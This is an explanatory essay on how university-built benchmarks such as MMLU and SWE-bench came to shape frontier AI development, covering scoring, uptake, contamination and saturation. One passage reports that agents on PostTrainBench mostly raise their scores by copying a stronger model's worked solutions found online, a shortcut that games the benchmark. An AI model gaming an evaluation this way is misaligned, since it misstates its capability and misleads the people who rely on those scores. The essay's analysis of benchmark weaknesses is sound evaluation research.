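# University-built benchmarks and their influence on frontier AI development

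## What a benchmark is and why universities build them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI models. University groups wrote several of the best-known ones. Hardly any university can still train a model that competes with those of the frontier developers, the companies (including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic) that train the most capable general AI models. But these far richer companies test their models on benchmarks written by small academic groups. If the companies also change their work to score well, then writing a benchmark is an inexpensive way to influence them. Whether they do depends a good deal on how a benchmark works in practice.

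### How one question becomes a score

A simple example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, which are programs that continue a text by predicting what comes next. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). Each question is called an item. In one high school mathematics item, which uses made-up units, 4 daps equal 7 yaps and 5 yaps equal 3 baps. The model must find how many daps equal 42 baps, choosing from (A) 28, (B) 21, (C) 40 and (D) 30. Since 42 baps equal 70 yaps, and 70 yaps equal 40 daps, the right option is C. That letter is the reference answer, which the testers keep out of the model's input.

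The model receives each question as part of a longer prompt. The prompt opens with a line naming the subject, followed by up to five solved examples from that subject, the new question with its four options, and the word "Answer" with a colon. The model then assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Hendrycks and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the letters A to D and took the most probable letter as the model's answer. For the question about daps, the answer from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was C.

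Under the scoring rule, a model gets one point for each answer that matches the reference answer and none otherwise. Accuracy is the number of points divided by the number of items. MMLU's test set has 14,079 items, and the largest version of GPT-3 answered 43.9% of them correctly, or roughly 6,180.

Blind guessing earns 25% on questions with four options, so GPT-3's score of 43.9% overstates how much it knew. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses evenly at the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. By this crude estimate, GPT-3 knew about a quarter of the answers. The standard error of such a score is about 0.4 percentage points over the whole test, but about 5 points for a subject with 100 items, the smallest number MMLU allows. A two-point gap between two models is therefore unlikely to be due to chance on the full exam, but means very little in a single subject.

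Rewording the prompt also shifts MMLU results by around 4% to 5%, far more than the sampling error, according to *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index report from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). A benchmark score therefore depends on both the model and the test procedure.

This matters more for an agent benchmark, whose items require many steps with tools. In SWE-bench, for example, the model has to repair real software. The testers need a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. It passes files to the model, runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. The scorer then runs a set of software tests on the repaired program and checks whether they pass, instead of comparing the model's answer with a reference letter.

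Many benchmarks also have a leaderboard, a public ranking of the models tested so far. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argues that these rankings are what make benchmarks valuable. Researchers who retested older image-recognition models on new data found that the models' percentage scores changed but their order largely held. Hardt is less confident in rankings of language models. Their developers train them on different and mostly undisclosed text, so one model may rank higher only because its training data resembled the test.

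### Why a university can afford to write one

Training compute is the computing work that sets a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. The largest GPT-3 model has 175 billion of them. Inference compute is the work of running the finished model on an input. Developers need enormous amounts of both, but someone building a benchmark needs only enough inference compute to test existing models on the items.

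Testing a model takes far less computation than training one. Leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens over more than 100 days, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), another chapter of the AI Index. Running MMLU takes about 14 million tokens, roughly a millionth as many, even at a generous thousand tokens per prompt. Each token also takes more computation in training, because training has to adjust the parameters as well as compute an output. Agent benchmarks and models that write out long reasoning need considerably more computation for inference, but the tester still doesn't have to train a model.

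The MMLU group tested GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, an interface that lets outsiders use a company's model, so it did not need its own copy. Graduate and undergraduate students collected the exam questions by hand from free online sources, including practice material for the Graduate Record Examination and the United States Medical Licensing Examination.

The same researchers also tried to improve a model's performance on law. They trained RoBERTa, a language model that was small by the standards of 2020, on about 2,000 extra law questions, and it scored 32.8% on MMLU's professional law section. Further training on some 1.6 million summaries of legal cases raised its score only to 36.1%.

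Since then companies have taken over model building almost completely. Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, keeps a list of notable models, and Stanford HAI counted the entries for 2025 as of 12 February 2026. Of the 95 models, companies built 87, joint teams of companies and universities built five, a university built one, and other organisations built two. Epoch picks the models by hand and keeps adding older ones, so the exact figures will change, but no plausible revision would close a gap that large. From 2014 to 2025, Stanford and Tsinghua had the most models on the list of any university, with 26 each, while Google had 191.

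An academic group that wants to affect the most capable models can write a test for them, even though it cannot build a competing model.

### ImageNet, GLUE and MMLU

The practice is older than language models. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a yearly image recognition contest that a group based mainly at Stanford began in 2010. Entrants had to name the object in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories. They received more than a million labelled photographs for training and a separate batch without labels, and the organisers' server marked their guesses for that batch. From 2011 on the organisers kept the batch's labels secret, which made it an early example of a private test set. More than fifty institutions took part in the first five years.

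*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists the winning error rates in the ImageNet contest, where an answer counted as right if the true label was among the program's five best guesses. The rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, won. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) dates the start of the "deep learning revolution" to that result. By 2017 the rate was 2.25%, against about 5% for a trained human, and the organisers retired the classification contest. ImageNet is the standard example of a university benchmark that gave a field a shared target. It is an imperfect precedent for later tests because it also supplied a huge set of training images, and some of its influence came from that data and would have existed without the contest.

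*GLUE* (General Language Understanding Evaluation; Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) brought the format to language by combining nine existing English tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, into a single average score with a public leaderboard. The team came from New York University, the University of Washington and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Companies started using the benchmark immediately. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a "testbed and showcase" for the developers of OpenAI's GPT, which scored 72.8, and Google's BERT, which scored 80.2.

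GLUE did not last long as a yardstick. To see how much room for improvement remained, Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, gave crowd workers brief instructions and 20 examples per task, and measured an average score of 87.1. The top model score was 83.9 on 24 May 2019 and 88.4 by early July. On SuperGLUE, a successor with harder tasks, models took about a year to come close to the human level.

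Researchers at Berkeley, Columbia, Chicago and Illinois built MMLU in response to this pattern. They reasoned that language models had by then been trained on much of the internet, while existing tests covered only a small part of what that text contains. They therefore wrote an exam in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional medicine. They supplied no large training set because they assumed that a model should already have learned the material in pretraining.

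In the first results, the three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored about 25%, no better than guessing, while the largest scored 43.9%. Its scores varied widely by subject, with 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry. UnifiedQA, a much smaller model, did better overall, at 48.9%, because its developers had trained it specifically on question answering. Crowd workers without specialist knowledge scored 34.5%. Expert accuracy was estimated at 89.8%, based on the scores of top human candidates where available and an educated guess elsewhere.

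Developers soon began reporting MMLU scores routinely when they introduced models. *BTLM-3B-8K* (2023), a paper on a small language model, includes a table in which the new model scores 28.1% and its rivals score between 26.0% and 27.1%. The developers reported this comparison even though every model in it was within a few points of guessing. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), with which the French company Mistral introduced a larger model, also cites MMLU. Hardt writes that chief executives at the top of the industry began reciting their companies' MMLU scores in presentations to shareholders. This uptake, meaning that developers reported scores when they released models, is remarkable for an exam that students had put together from free practice questions, but it does not establish that anyone built a model differently because of MMLU.

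MMLU no longer separates the best models. Stanford HAI reports that leading models meet or exceed the human level on it, as they do on ImageNet and SuperGLUE, though people still cite it widely. Wolfe's *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark* describes an audit that found errors in about 6.5% of the questions, so the practical ceiling is somewhat below 100%. MMLU-Pro, a harder version from 2024, has ten options per question instead of four. It initially separated the models again, with two OpenAI models that were one point apart on MMLU scoring nine points apart on the new test. By early 2026, the fifteen best models on MMLU-Pro all scored between 87% and just over 91%.

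### Four terms for what goes wrong

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so close to its ceiling that it can no longer reliably distinguish them. Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's questions or answers. The model can then score well from memory.

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies it to machine learning. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the rule of thumb that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. The law is awkward for anyone who hopes to influence developers through a benchmark, because they want developers to make the test their target.

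### Universities, non-profits and companies

Universities, non-profits and companies all build benchmarks, and discussions of "academic" or "independent" benchmarks often group them together even though their means and motives differ. University groups rely on students and research grants, and their reward is mostly publication and citation. Non-profits such as Epoch AI or the Center for AI Safety can hire permanent staff and raise money from donors for a particular test. Companies have larger budgets, but those that sell models have an interest in tests on which their own models do well. The claim that a small group can steer much richer ones needs evidence from universities above all, because a company's adoption of a test that another company paid for is weak evidence of what a professor and a few students can do.

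Benchmarks from universities, companies and non-profits are understandably lumped together, since people and projects often cross between the three. GLUE had a DeepMind co-author, and SuperGLUE had co-authors at DeepMind and Facebook. Dan Hendrycks, who led MMLU at Berkeley, went on to direct the Center for AI Safety. In January 2025 that organisation and Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing services to AI developers, released Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions. Academics around the world contributed questions, but a non-profit and a company organised the work, so its success or failure is weak evidence about what a university group can do alone.

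## The argument that a benchmark steers AI developers

People who build benchmarks often describe them as a way to steer the field. The 2022 paper *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, which introduced Stanford's HELM collection of tests, opens with "Benchmarks orient AI". Dan Hendrycks, who led MMLU, drafted the Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics* in 2022 with help from Thomas Woodside. Hendrycks writes that anyone who wants to influence machine learning must define metrics for the problems they care about and turn them into benchmarks. Jason Wei made two fairly popular tests, including MGSM, which came out of Google. In *Successful language model evals*, Wei calls good tests the "objective function" for AI researchers, meaning the quantity they work to maximise.

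In an older version of this argument, a benchmark influenced researchers because their funder ran it. In 1987 the US military's research funder, DARPA, ran a speech recognition benchmark on which the best AI did no better than simple statistical methods. Quanta Magazine reports that the result helped bring on an "AI winter", a long slump in interest and funding. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, benchmarks have since grown from a tool for funding decisions into the main way to evaluate models and coordinate research. A university group doesn't control Google's budget, so its benchmark has to influence the company in some other way.

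### Five premises

A small group can steer much richer developers with a benchmark only if five things are true. People often offer evidence for one of them as if it showed the others were true too.

1. A small group can afford to build the test. John Yang, one of the creators of SWE-bench, gave an encouraging account in Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026). Yang and Carlos Jimenez sketched the idea on a whiteboard in one day and spent the next three or four months making the results reproducible. They had no money to pay people to write software tests, as OpenAI had done for an earlier coding benchmark, so they collected tests that already existed. The premise fails if a test that is hard enough for current models costs more than a research grant can cover. That is a live worry: on the podcast Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, the host speaks of benchmarks that now take millions of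 dollars to build.

2. Developers report the scores. This is far from automatic. Developers ignored SWE-bench when it came out in October 2023, according to Latent Space, in *After SWE-bench, Code Clash & SOTA Coding Benchmarks*, and it became the industry standard only after the launch of Devin, a coding agent from the company Cognition. Release announcements that seldom included university-built tests, or that dropped them once companies had their own, would count against this premise.

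3. Developers train towards the test. A company can report a score that nobody looked at until the model was finished. Wei describes a different practice, in which a key part of a team leader's job is to decide which test the team should optimise, and researchers check the score repeatedly while a model trains. To refute this premise, one would need records showing that developers ran the test only on finished models and chose their training tasks without regard to it. Outsiders rarely see such records, so they have to rely on indirect signs.

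4. Training towards the test changes what developers would otherwise have done. Coding is a difficult case for this premise because companies had commercial reasons to work on it anyway. Wei believes that many more people took an interest in coding models after OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot succeeded, which suggests that products drew attention to the tests and not the other way round. If developers had already planned and funded the same work before the benchmark appeared, or if the ability improved at the same pace before and after, the benchmark had no counterfactual influence.

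5. The effect lasts long enough to matter. Most benchmarks saturate within months and very good ones last a year or two, by the Epoch AI host's reckoning. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking there, points to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023 that models saturated about two years later. The premise would be false if developers usually solved or abandoned a test before they could finish a model trained with it in mind. The effect can outlast the test itself, though, since a company may keep the training tasks it made and other researchers may write sequels.

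### Citations, accuracy and marketing

A benchmark's leverage is how much it changes developers' work relative to its cost. None of the usual signs of a successful benchmark measures this directly.

A citation count alone doesn't show whether a benchmark influenced developers. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, as Moritz Hardt notes in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. CIFAR-10 did influence development, because engineers often tried new model designs on it before scaling up the promising ones to ImageNet. But the count would be the same if the researchers had only run the test on their finished models and changed nothing in response.

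Marketing is harder to tell apart from leverage, because both put a benchmark's name in a release announcement. A company could run twenty tests on a finished model and publish only the five with the best results. The creators of those five benchmarks would get publicity and the company would get good scores, but it would not have trained the model any differently. Wei counts a test as successful if breakthrough papers use it and the community trusts it. Those are reasonable criteria for uptake and reputation, but they do not show whether the test changed anyone's plans.

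A benchmark's influence on developers is separate from its accuracy. In *Compass and certificate*, Sanmi Koyejo distinguishes two uses of a benchmark: as a compass, which a model's builders use to check whether they are improving it, and as a certificate, which outsiders use to judge whether it is fit for use. ImageNet was a good compass but a poor certificate, because models lost eleven to fourteen percentage points when retested but largely kept their order. Koyejo adds that the order does not always survive, and that a "magnetized compass" can lead a whole field in the wrong direction. The influence of such a benchmark would be large and entirely harmful.

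### A worked example with invented numbers

A simple formula makes it easier to see how the premises combine:

L = p·q·s·B·T/C

L is how many dollars of developers' work a benchmark redirects per dollar spent on it. C is the cost of building and maintaining the benchmark, and p is the chance that developers adopt it. If they do, they shift a share s of their monthly spending B to the tested task for T months. The counterfactual share, q, is the fraction of that shift that they would not have made without the benchmark.

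The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a group spends $300,000 on a benchmark, and developers together spend $500 million a month. If they adopt the benchmark, they move 1% of their spending, or $5 million a month, towards its task for 12 months, which comes to $60 million. Assuming they would have done four fifths of this work anyway (q = 0.2), the benchmark caused $12 million of the spending. Dividing that by the benchmark's cost gives a leverage of 40.

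The leverage of 40 applies only once uptake is certain. If the chance of uptake was 2% when the group started, the expected leverage was 40 × 0.02 = 0.8, so each dollar spent on the test would redirect 80 cents on average. If the test also lasts half as long and costs twice as much, leverage falls by a factor of four, to 10 if uptake is certain and 0.2 if its chance is 2%.

Treating the terms as independent is a simplification. If the tested task takes $60 million of work to solve, doubling monthly spending on it cuts the time from twelve months to six and leaves L unchanged. In that case, the amount of work the test demands matters, and fast saturation is partly a sign that developers took the test seriously.

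A higher chance of uptake can also come with a lower counterfactual share. A test of something companies already sell is more likely to catch on, but the companies would have done most of the work anyway. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.02, for instance, the chance of uptake is five times as high as before, but the expected leverage is 0.4, half the earlier figure. A group that picks a fashionable topic to get noticed may therefore have less influence than one that picks a topic with a lower chance of uptake.

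The formula counts dollars but has no term for what they achieve. Moving a million dollars from one useful project to another may do little good, and moving it towards a badly designed test may do harm.

### Survivorship bias

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from successes while overlooking failures. If fifty groups each build a test like the one above, they spend $15 million in total. If, on average, one of them succeeds and redirects $12 million, the whole effort has a leverage of 0.8. Someone who studies only the successful test will calculate a leverage of 40, which is correct for that test but fifty times too high as an estimate for the next group to try.

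In *Benchmarks should shape the frontier, not just measure it* (2026), Snorkel AI praises SWE-bench, MMLU, GPQA and several other benchmarks, and says their lasting impact is a reminder that small teams have "enormous agency" to advance the field. Because Snorkel chose these examples for their impact, they show that such influence is possible but not how often it happens. Snorkel also has a commercial interest in more demand for evaluation, since it works on data and evaluation for AI developers. It has committed $3 million to its Open Benchmarks Grants, which fund benchmarks and related infrastructure, and had received more than 100 applications by April 2026.

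At the invented price of $300,000 per test, Snorkel's $3 million would pay for ten tests. If each had an independent 2% chance of being adopted by developers, the chance that they would adopt at least one is about 18%. A funder choosing among a hundred applications should do better if its reviewers can predict which tests developers will adopt.

There are good reasons to expect a few benchmarks to succeed and most to fail. Hendrycks points out that a benchmark has to meet many criteria at once, and missing just one can make it fail. The Center for AI Safety page lists six: ease of use, the cost of running it, its connection to a real problem, tractability, how hard it is to game, and whether researchers can find new methods that improve the score. If a typical benchmark had an independent 50% chance of meeting each criterion, only one in 64 would meet all six. Researchers also prefer tests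 that others already use, so popular benchmarks tend to become more popular.

Some failures are known because successful researchers mention them. Yang went on to build CodeClash, in which programs written by different models compete against each other. Yang thinks it copes better with saturation than ordinary tests because it has no top score, but it has not caught on as much as Yang's later ProgramBench. Wei once made a benchmark of microscope images of diseased tissue, which gathered about 40 citations and no following outside medical image analysis. Groups that never made a successful benchmark don't get interviewed about their failures, so the failure rate is probably higher than these anecdotes suggest.

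### Advice on winning uptake

Benchmark authors can raise p, and Hendrycks and Wei largely agree on how. Both want a benchmark to have enough items to reveal small improvements. Wei recommends at least 1,000, and Hendrycks recommends a few thousand, enough to detect a gain of 1%. If a model answers half the items correctly, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 items and 1 point with 2,500. Both also insist on a single headline number. Wei admired HELM but thought its first version had far too many metrics and subsets.

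Whether developers use a benchmark depends heavily on how convenient it is. Wei thinks that BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, never became widely used because it was so much trouble to run, even though its results were informative. Hendrycks warns that some company laboratories ban widely used software packages, so a careless choice of tools can prevent a benchmark's intended users from running it. A trustworthy answer key matters just as much. Wei stopped using Natural Questions, a question-answering test, once GPT-4 was so good that a mismatch with the key more often meant an error in the key than in the model's answer.

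The remaining advice concerns promotion. Each benchmark on Wei's list of successes had a major paper that claimed a victory on it, such as Google's BERT paper for GLUE and, later, the Gopher and Chinchilla papers for MMLU. Wei therefore offers to run new tests on other people's models, expecting those who do well to publicize the results. It also helps to win over managers, who can ask their staff to use the test. MGSM gained some popularity at Google partly because Wei had built it with a colleague from another team. A professor has no managers inside OpenAI or Google to win over, so a university group can make much less use of this method, and experience from inside a company probably makes adoption look easier than it is.

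It's also hard to know which parts of the advice matter. Wei says that most unsuccessful benchmarks make at least one of seven mistakes, but some successful ones make them too. Wei lists GLUE and SuperGLUE as successes and also uses them as the example of saturating too quickly. Terminal-Bench, which Snorkel presents as an example to follow, had only 74 tasks in its third version, far short of the recommended 1,000. Finding out what helps would require comparing how often successful and unsuccessful benchmarks follow each rule, which neither Wei nor Hendrycks does.

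Some of the rules can make a test worse at measuring. Combining many tasks into one score makes a benchmark easier to report, but Hardt compares it to adding up votes in an election, where every method has flaws. Adding a few weak models to a popular multi-task benchmark can change which strong model ranks first.

### Hard at launch or hard to game

Many benchmark authors aim for very low scores at launch. Andy Konwinski (2024), in *AI benchmarks should be like unit tests*, argued that a test the best models fail will focus engineers on the most valuable improvements, much as a failing software test shows a programmer what to fix. His example was SWE-bench, where the top score was then 12.5%. Hendrycks likewise suggests removing the parts that models have already solved. Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, recommends low launch scores in the guide *How to Build Good Benchmarks*. Press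 (2026) also argues that scores near zero show that models have not memorised the answers, even when a test uses public data. Such scores are good evidence about the models available at launch, but they can't rule out contamination in later ones.

In *What does your benchmark actually measure?* (June 2026), Shashwat Goel argues that benchmark developers should not aim for low scores at launch. If they test a model on a pool of candidate items and keep only the 30% it gets wrong, that model scores 0% by construction. If its errors were random, a second model of the same ability would score 70%, and the increase would not reflect any progress.

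Goel accepts that real errors are not purely random, but a milder version of the problem remains. Suppose that 20% of the items in the pool are too hard for both models, and that each model answers the other items correctly seven times out of eight. The first model then gets 70% of the pool right, as before. Of the items it gets wrong, two thirds are too hard for it and one third are slips. The second model will get most of the slips right and score about 29% on the finished test. An observer could easily take the rise from 0% to 29% as a sign that developers had responded to the benchmark.

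A low score may also mean that a test is unfair. In ProgramBench, models must rebuild existing programs without seeing their source code, and every frontier model scored 0% at its launch in 2026. The essay *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* argues that the tasks cannot be done as set. GPT-5.5 solved one of the 200 tasks about a week later, so the claim is wrong for at least that task, but a score of zero alone is not enough to tell whether a test is hard or broken.

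Goel's deeper concern is that after a benchmark launches successfully, developers start looking for the easiest way to raise their scores. PostTrainBench, for example, gives an AI agent ten hours and one processor to improve a small language model, and is meant to measure progress towards AI that improves itself. By Goel's account, the best agents mostly find worked solutions from a stronger model online and train the small model to imitate them. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to copy, so a higher score is weak evidence of progress towards self-improving AI.

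Goel wants benchmark authors to ask, before release, what a model trained to score 90% on similar items would still be unable to do. They can also train small models on their own benchmark, or ask a coding agent to look for exploits. Goel's team used a coding agent this way on a current project and rethought the whole evaluation because of what it found. This extra work raises C, but it should also lengthen T and make it more likely that the redirected spending goes somewhere useful. These checks are compatible with making benchmarks hard, and Goel notes that Press also warns about shortcuts, in a section of his guide that readers tend to overlook. For anyone who wants to steer developers, Goel's test is the better one to apply first, because a popular benchmark that contains a shortcut will steer them towards the shortcut.

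### Hardt's diagnosis

Hardt agrees that machine learning has advanced mainly through competition on leaderboards, but he thinks people noticed this in hindsight and have little theory to explain it. Statisticians advise keeping test data locked away because researchers who repeatedly adjust their models to the same test may end up fitting its quirks. Machine learning researchers instead put their test sets on the internet and reused them for years. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because they worked when they should have failed. The main ImageNet-era designs even kept the same ranking when researchers retrained them on ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images made to differ from ImageNet in almost everything but size.

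He is also drawn to the criticism that benchmarks serve industry's aims and give large technology companies a structural advantage. If that is right, some of the influence goes from companies to benchmarks. Academics who want companies to notice their tests may choose topics the companies already care about, which would raise p and lower q.

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) propose making language model rankings more reliable by giving every model the same training for a particular benchmark before comparing them. This makes the comparison fairer, but it would also remove much of what a developer gains by preparing for the test on its own. Someone who wants an accurate ranking should welcome that, but someone who builds a benchmark to influence what developers train on has more reason to hesitate, because that gain is part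 of what makes developers respond.

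## SWE-bench: how a university test became an industry standard

SWE-bench is the clearest example of a university benchmark that AI companies adopted. Six of its seven creators worked at Princeton and the seventh at the University of Chicago. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models could do the everyday work of a programmer. The standard coding test at the time, OpenAI's HumanEval, consisted mostly of self-contained problems that take a few lines of code.

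### Building a test from other people's repairs

SWE-bench draws its raw material from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Each project's files and their history are kept in a repository. Users report bugs or request features by opening an issue. Someone with a solution proposes a change to the code, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it if they approve. Careful programmers include tests that check whether the change works. A merged pull request can therefore supply a problem, a reference solution and a way to mark other solutions, so the benchmark's creators don't have to write any of them.

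Jimenez and colleagues turned pull requests into items in three steps:

1. They picked 12 popular projects written in the programming language Python and downloaded 93,139 pull requests. The projects include Django, which runs websites, and scikit-learn, a machine learning library.
2. They kept merged pull requests that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests. A script identified the issue by looking for phrases such as "fixes #24". This left 11,407.
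3. They restored each project to its state just before the change, added the new tests and ran them. Then they applied the programmer's solution and ran the tests again. They kept an item only if at least one test failed the first time and passed the second. They dropped items that would not install, and tried to remove those whose tests used a name that first appeared in the solution, since nobody could guess it from the issue.

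The third step left 2,294 items, or 2.5% of the original pull requests. Of these, 850 come from Django and 11 come from Flask, a smaller tool for building websites.

Jimenez and colleagues did not publish a total cost, but it was probably small by industry standards. They hired no crowd workers, and they ran GPT-4 on only a quarter of the items because of their budget. They also trained two small models, called SWE-Llama, on repairs from 37 other projects. This took 456 processor-hours, which would cost less than $1,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. They thanked the US National Science Foundation and the software company Oracle for research funding.

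Most of the expense was probably the researchers' time, because they had to work out by hand how to install each release of each project. Yang told Snorkel AI that finding the items wasn't hard, but making the results reproducible took months. Several of the same people later worked on SWE-smith, a method for producing training tasks. In its abstract, reprinted in Princeton RSE's *NeurIPS spotlight*, they say comparable training datasets took hundreds of hours of human labour.

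### One item through the scorer

The item sphinx-8713 concerns Sphinx, a program that generates software documentation. According to the issue, Sphinx formats the "Other Parameters" section wrongly when a certain setting is on. Jimenez and colleagues gave SWE-Llama the issue, instructions and the full text of the files that the real solution changed, which came to 20,882 tokens. The model had to reply with a patch, a list of lines to add and remove.

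The scorer restores Sphinx to its old state, installs it, adds the hidden tests, applies the model's patch and runs the tests. There is no partial credit. To earn the point, the model has to pass every test that the original solution fixed. It also has to pass the tests that passed before the change, so it can't fix one feature by breaking another. The median item has one test of the first kind and 51 of the second.

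SWE-Llama edited the right function, but its code behaved as if the setting were always on. One of the hidden tests turns the setting off and compares the resulting documentation with the correct version. The two did not match, so SWE-Llama got zero for the item.

The best model in the first results, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 45 items, or 1.96%. GPT-4 solved none of the 574 it was tested on. The scores were low partly because of the test procedure. The projects average 438,000 lines of code, far too many for a prompt, so a keyword search chose which files the model would see. Limited to 27,000 tokens, the search missed every relevant file in almost half of the items. When Claude 2 received the right files, its score rose to 4.8%. The models also had to write the whole patch in one go, without running any code. Someone who built better software around the same model could therefore expect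 a much higher score.

### From Devin to the big companies

Yang remembers people saying that SWE-bench seemed impossible when it came out. Interest picked up only in March 2024, when the start-up Cognition launched Devin. Cognition's *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* reported a SWE-bench score of 13.86% for Devin, about seven times the previous best. Latent Space reports that the company had emailed Yang two weeks before the launch to say "we have a good number".

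Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) says that Devin solved 79 of 570 randomly chosen items. The standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so luck cannot explain its lead over Claude 2. But Devin could search the project, run code and correct its mistakes for up to 45 minutes, and 72% of its successes took more than ten minutes. Claude 2 could do none of this. The result showed that an agent could do far better than a model answering once, but it was weak evidence of whether Cognition had a better underlying model.

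Other groups soon built agents, including the SWE-bench team, which released an open-source program called SWE-agent. Konwinski noted that in May 2024 the runner-up on the leaderboard still scored only 3.8%. By 5 August the best agents had reached 20% on the full test and 43% on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 items that are more self-contained.

Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What's in a Benchmark?*, examined all 212 entries on the Lite and Verified leaderboards up to 18 September 2025. Companies submitted 106 of them, including 52 from firms with fewer than 50 employees and 32 from publicly traded companies such as Amazon, IBM and Google. Academic groups submitted 67, and another 25 came from university spin-offs or collaborations between academics and companies. Companies submitted most of the entries on Verified (74 of 133). On Lite they were the largest group but not a majority (32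 of 79), although Martinez and Franch write that most entries on both leaderboards came from industry.

The number of entries overstates how many groups took part, because some groups submitted the same agent repeatedly with different models. The 67 academic entries came from only eight submitters, while the 106 company entries came from 45. Universities were fairly competitive, with a best score of 67.6% on Verified against 76.8% for companies. But most of the top entries, whoever submitted them, used companies' proprietary models, especially Anthropic's Claude.

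### OpenAI pays for a clean-up

SWE-bench Verified, the version that became the standard, was a joint project with OpenAI. The company wanted to use SWE-bench in its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking dangerous abilities in its models. The framework treats skill at autonomous programming as one sign of risk, and a test with unsolvable items would make a model look less capable than it was. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), co-written with Jimenez and Yang, describes how the company addressed this problem.

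OpenAI recruited 93 software developers with Python experience to check 1,699 randomly chosen items. Three developers independently reviewed each item for vague issue descriptions and tests that would reject valid solutions. They rated the severity of each flaw from 0 to 3, and OpenAI discarded the item if any reviewer gave a 2 or a 3.

One faulty item, scikit-learn-14520, comes from an issue reporting that a setting has no effect. The hidden test requires the program to show a warning with the exact wording that the project's programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model cannot see, so a sensible repair would fail. The reviewers found tests that might reject valid solutions in 61.1% of the items and vague descriptions in 38.3%. In total, OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the items, which left about 540. It then chose 500, keeping as many of the hardest as it could.

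GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, scored 16% on the original test and 33.2% on Verified with the same scaffold. OpenAI checked whether it had just selected easier items and found that scores also rose among items of similar difficulty. The filter still removed many usable items. If GPT-4o solved a third of the items that passed the review and 16% overall, it must have solved roughly 8% of the rejected ones, so some of those were solvable. OpenAI says the filtering was probably overzealous.

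The review was also much bigger than anything the Princeton group had paid for. OpenAI gives no cost, but reviewing 1,699 items three times each takes 5,097 reviews, which would cost about $150,000 assuming half an hour per review at $60 an hour. The university researchers designed and built the test cheaply, but OpenAI paid to make it reliable enough for its own use, so it deserves some of the credit for the benchmark's later influence.

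Developers switched to Verified quickly. Martinez and Franch found that Verified caught up with Lite within two months in the autumn of 2024, at 41 entries each, and that Lite had almost stopped growing by 2025. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls Verified a standard metric in frontier model releases. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% over the preceding six months. By then OpenAI had stopped reporting its own scores because an audit had found faulty tests and contamination.

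| Date | Version | Score | System | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Full test | 1.96% | Claude 2 with keyword search | Jimenez and colleagues |
| March 2024 | Sample of 570 items | 13.86% | Devin | Cognition |
| August 2024 | Full test | 20% | Best on the leaderboard | OpenAI |
| August 2024 | Verified | 33.2% | GPT-4o with an open-source scaffold | OpenAI |
| September 2025 | Verified | 76.8% | Best on the leaderboard | Martinez and Franch |
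| February 2026 | Verified | 80.9% | Best reported | OpenAI |

The rise from 20% to 33.2% in August 2024 is not progress, since it comes from the change of test.

### Why this test spread

SWE-bench already had automatic scoring, realistic tasks and low first scores in October 2023, but it was mostly ignored for five months. The three features people usually credit for its success may therefore have been necessary, but they were not enough.

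The change came in March 2024, when Cognition AI had a product to show off, its agent Devin. According to The Decoder's *Open source AI agent SWE-agent nips at the heels of Cognition AI's*, Cognition had recently raised $21 million, but Devin was available only to selected developers from a waiting list. Most people couldn't try it, so a score on somebody else's test was among the best evidence Cognition could offer. The company also published its scoring software and Devin's code changes so that others could check the result. If SWE-bench had come out two years earlier, probably no agent could have achieved an impressive score and no start-up would have needed one.

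SWE-bench's design helps explain why Cognition chose it over other benchmarks. The company said that software tests give a clear pass or fail, and that the items come from real projects, unlike HumanEval's isolated functions. Satish Chandra, a software engineer at Google, gives a similar explanation in *Benchmarks for AI in Software Engineering*, published in Communications of the ACM. Machine learning researchers want large benchmarks with automatic scoring that they can use to improve a model step by step. Software engineers often build smaller benchmarks that match a particular product more closely, but these can be awkward to set up and may need people to judge the answers. Chandra thinks these drawbacks make them useless to machine learning researchers, even though SWE-bench covers only a narrow part of programming.

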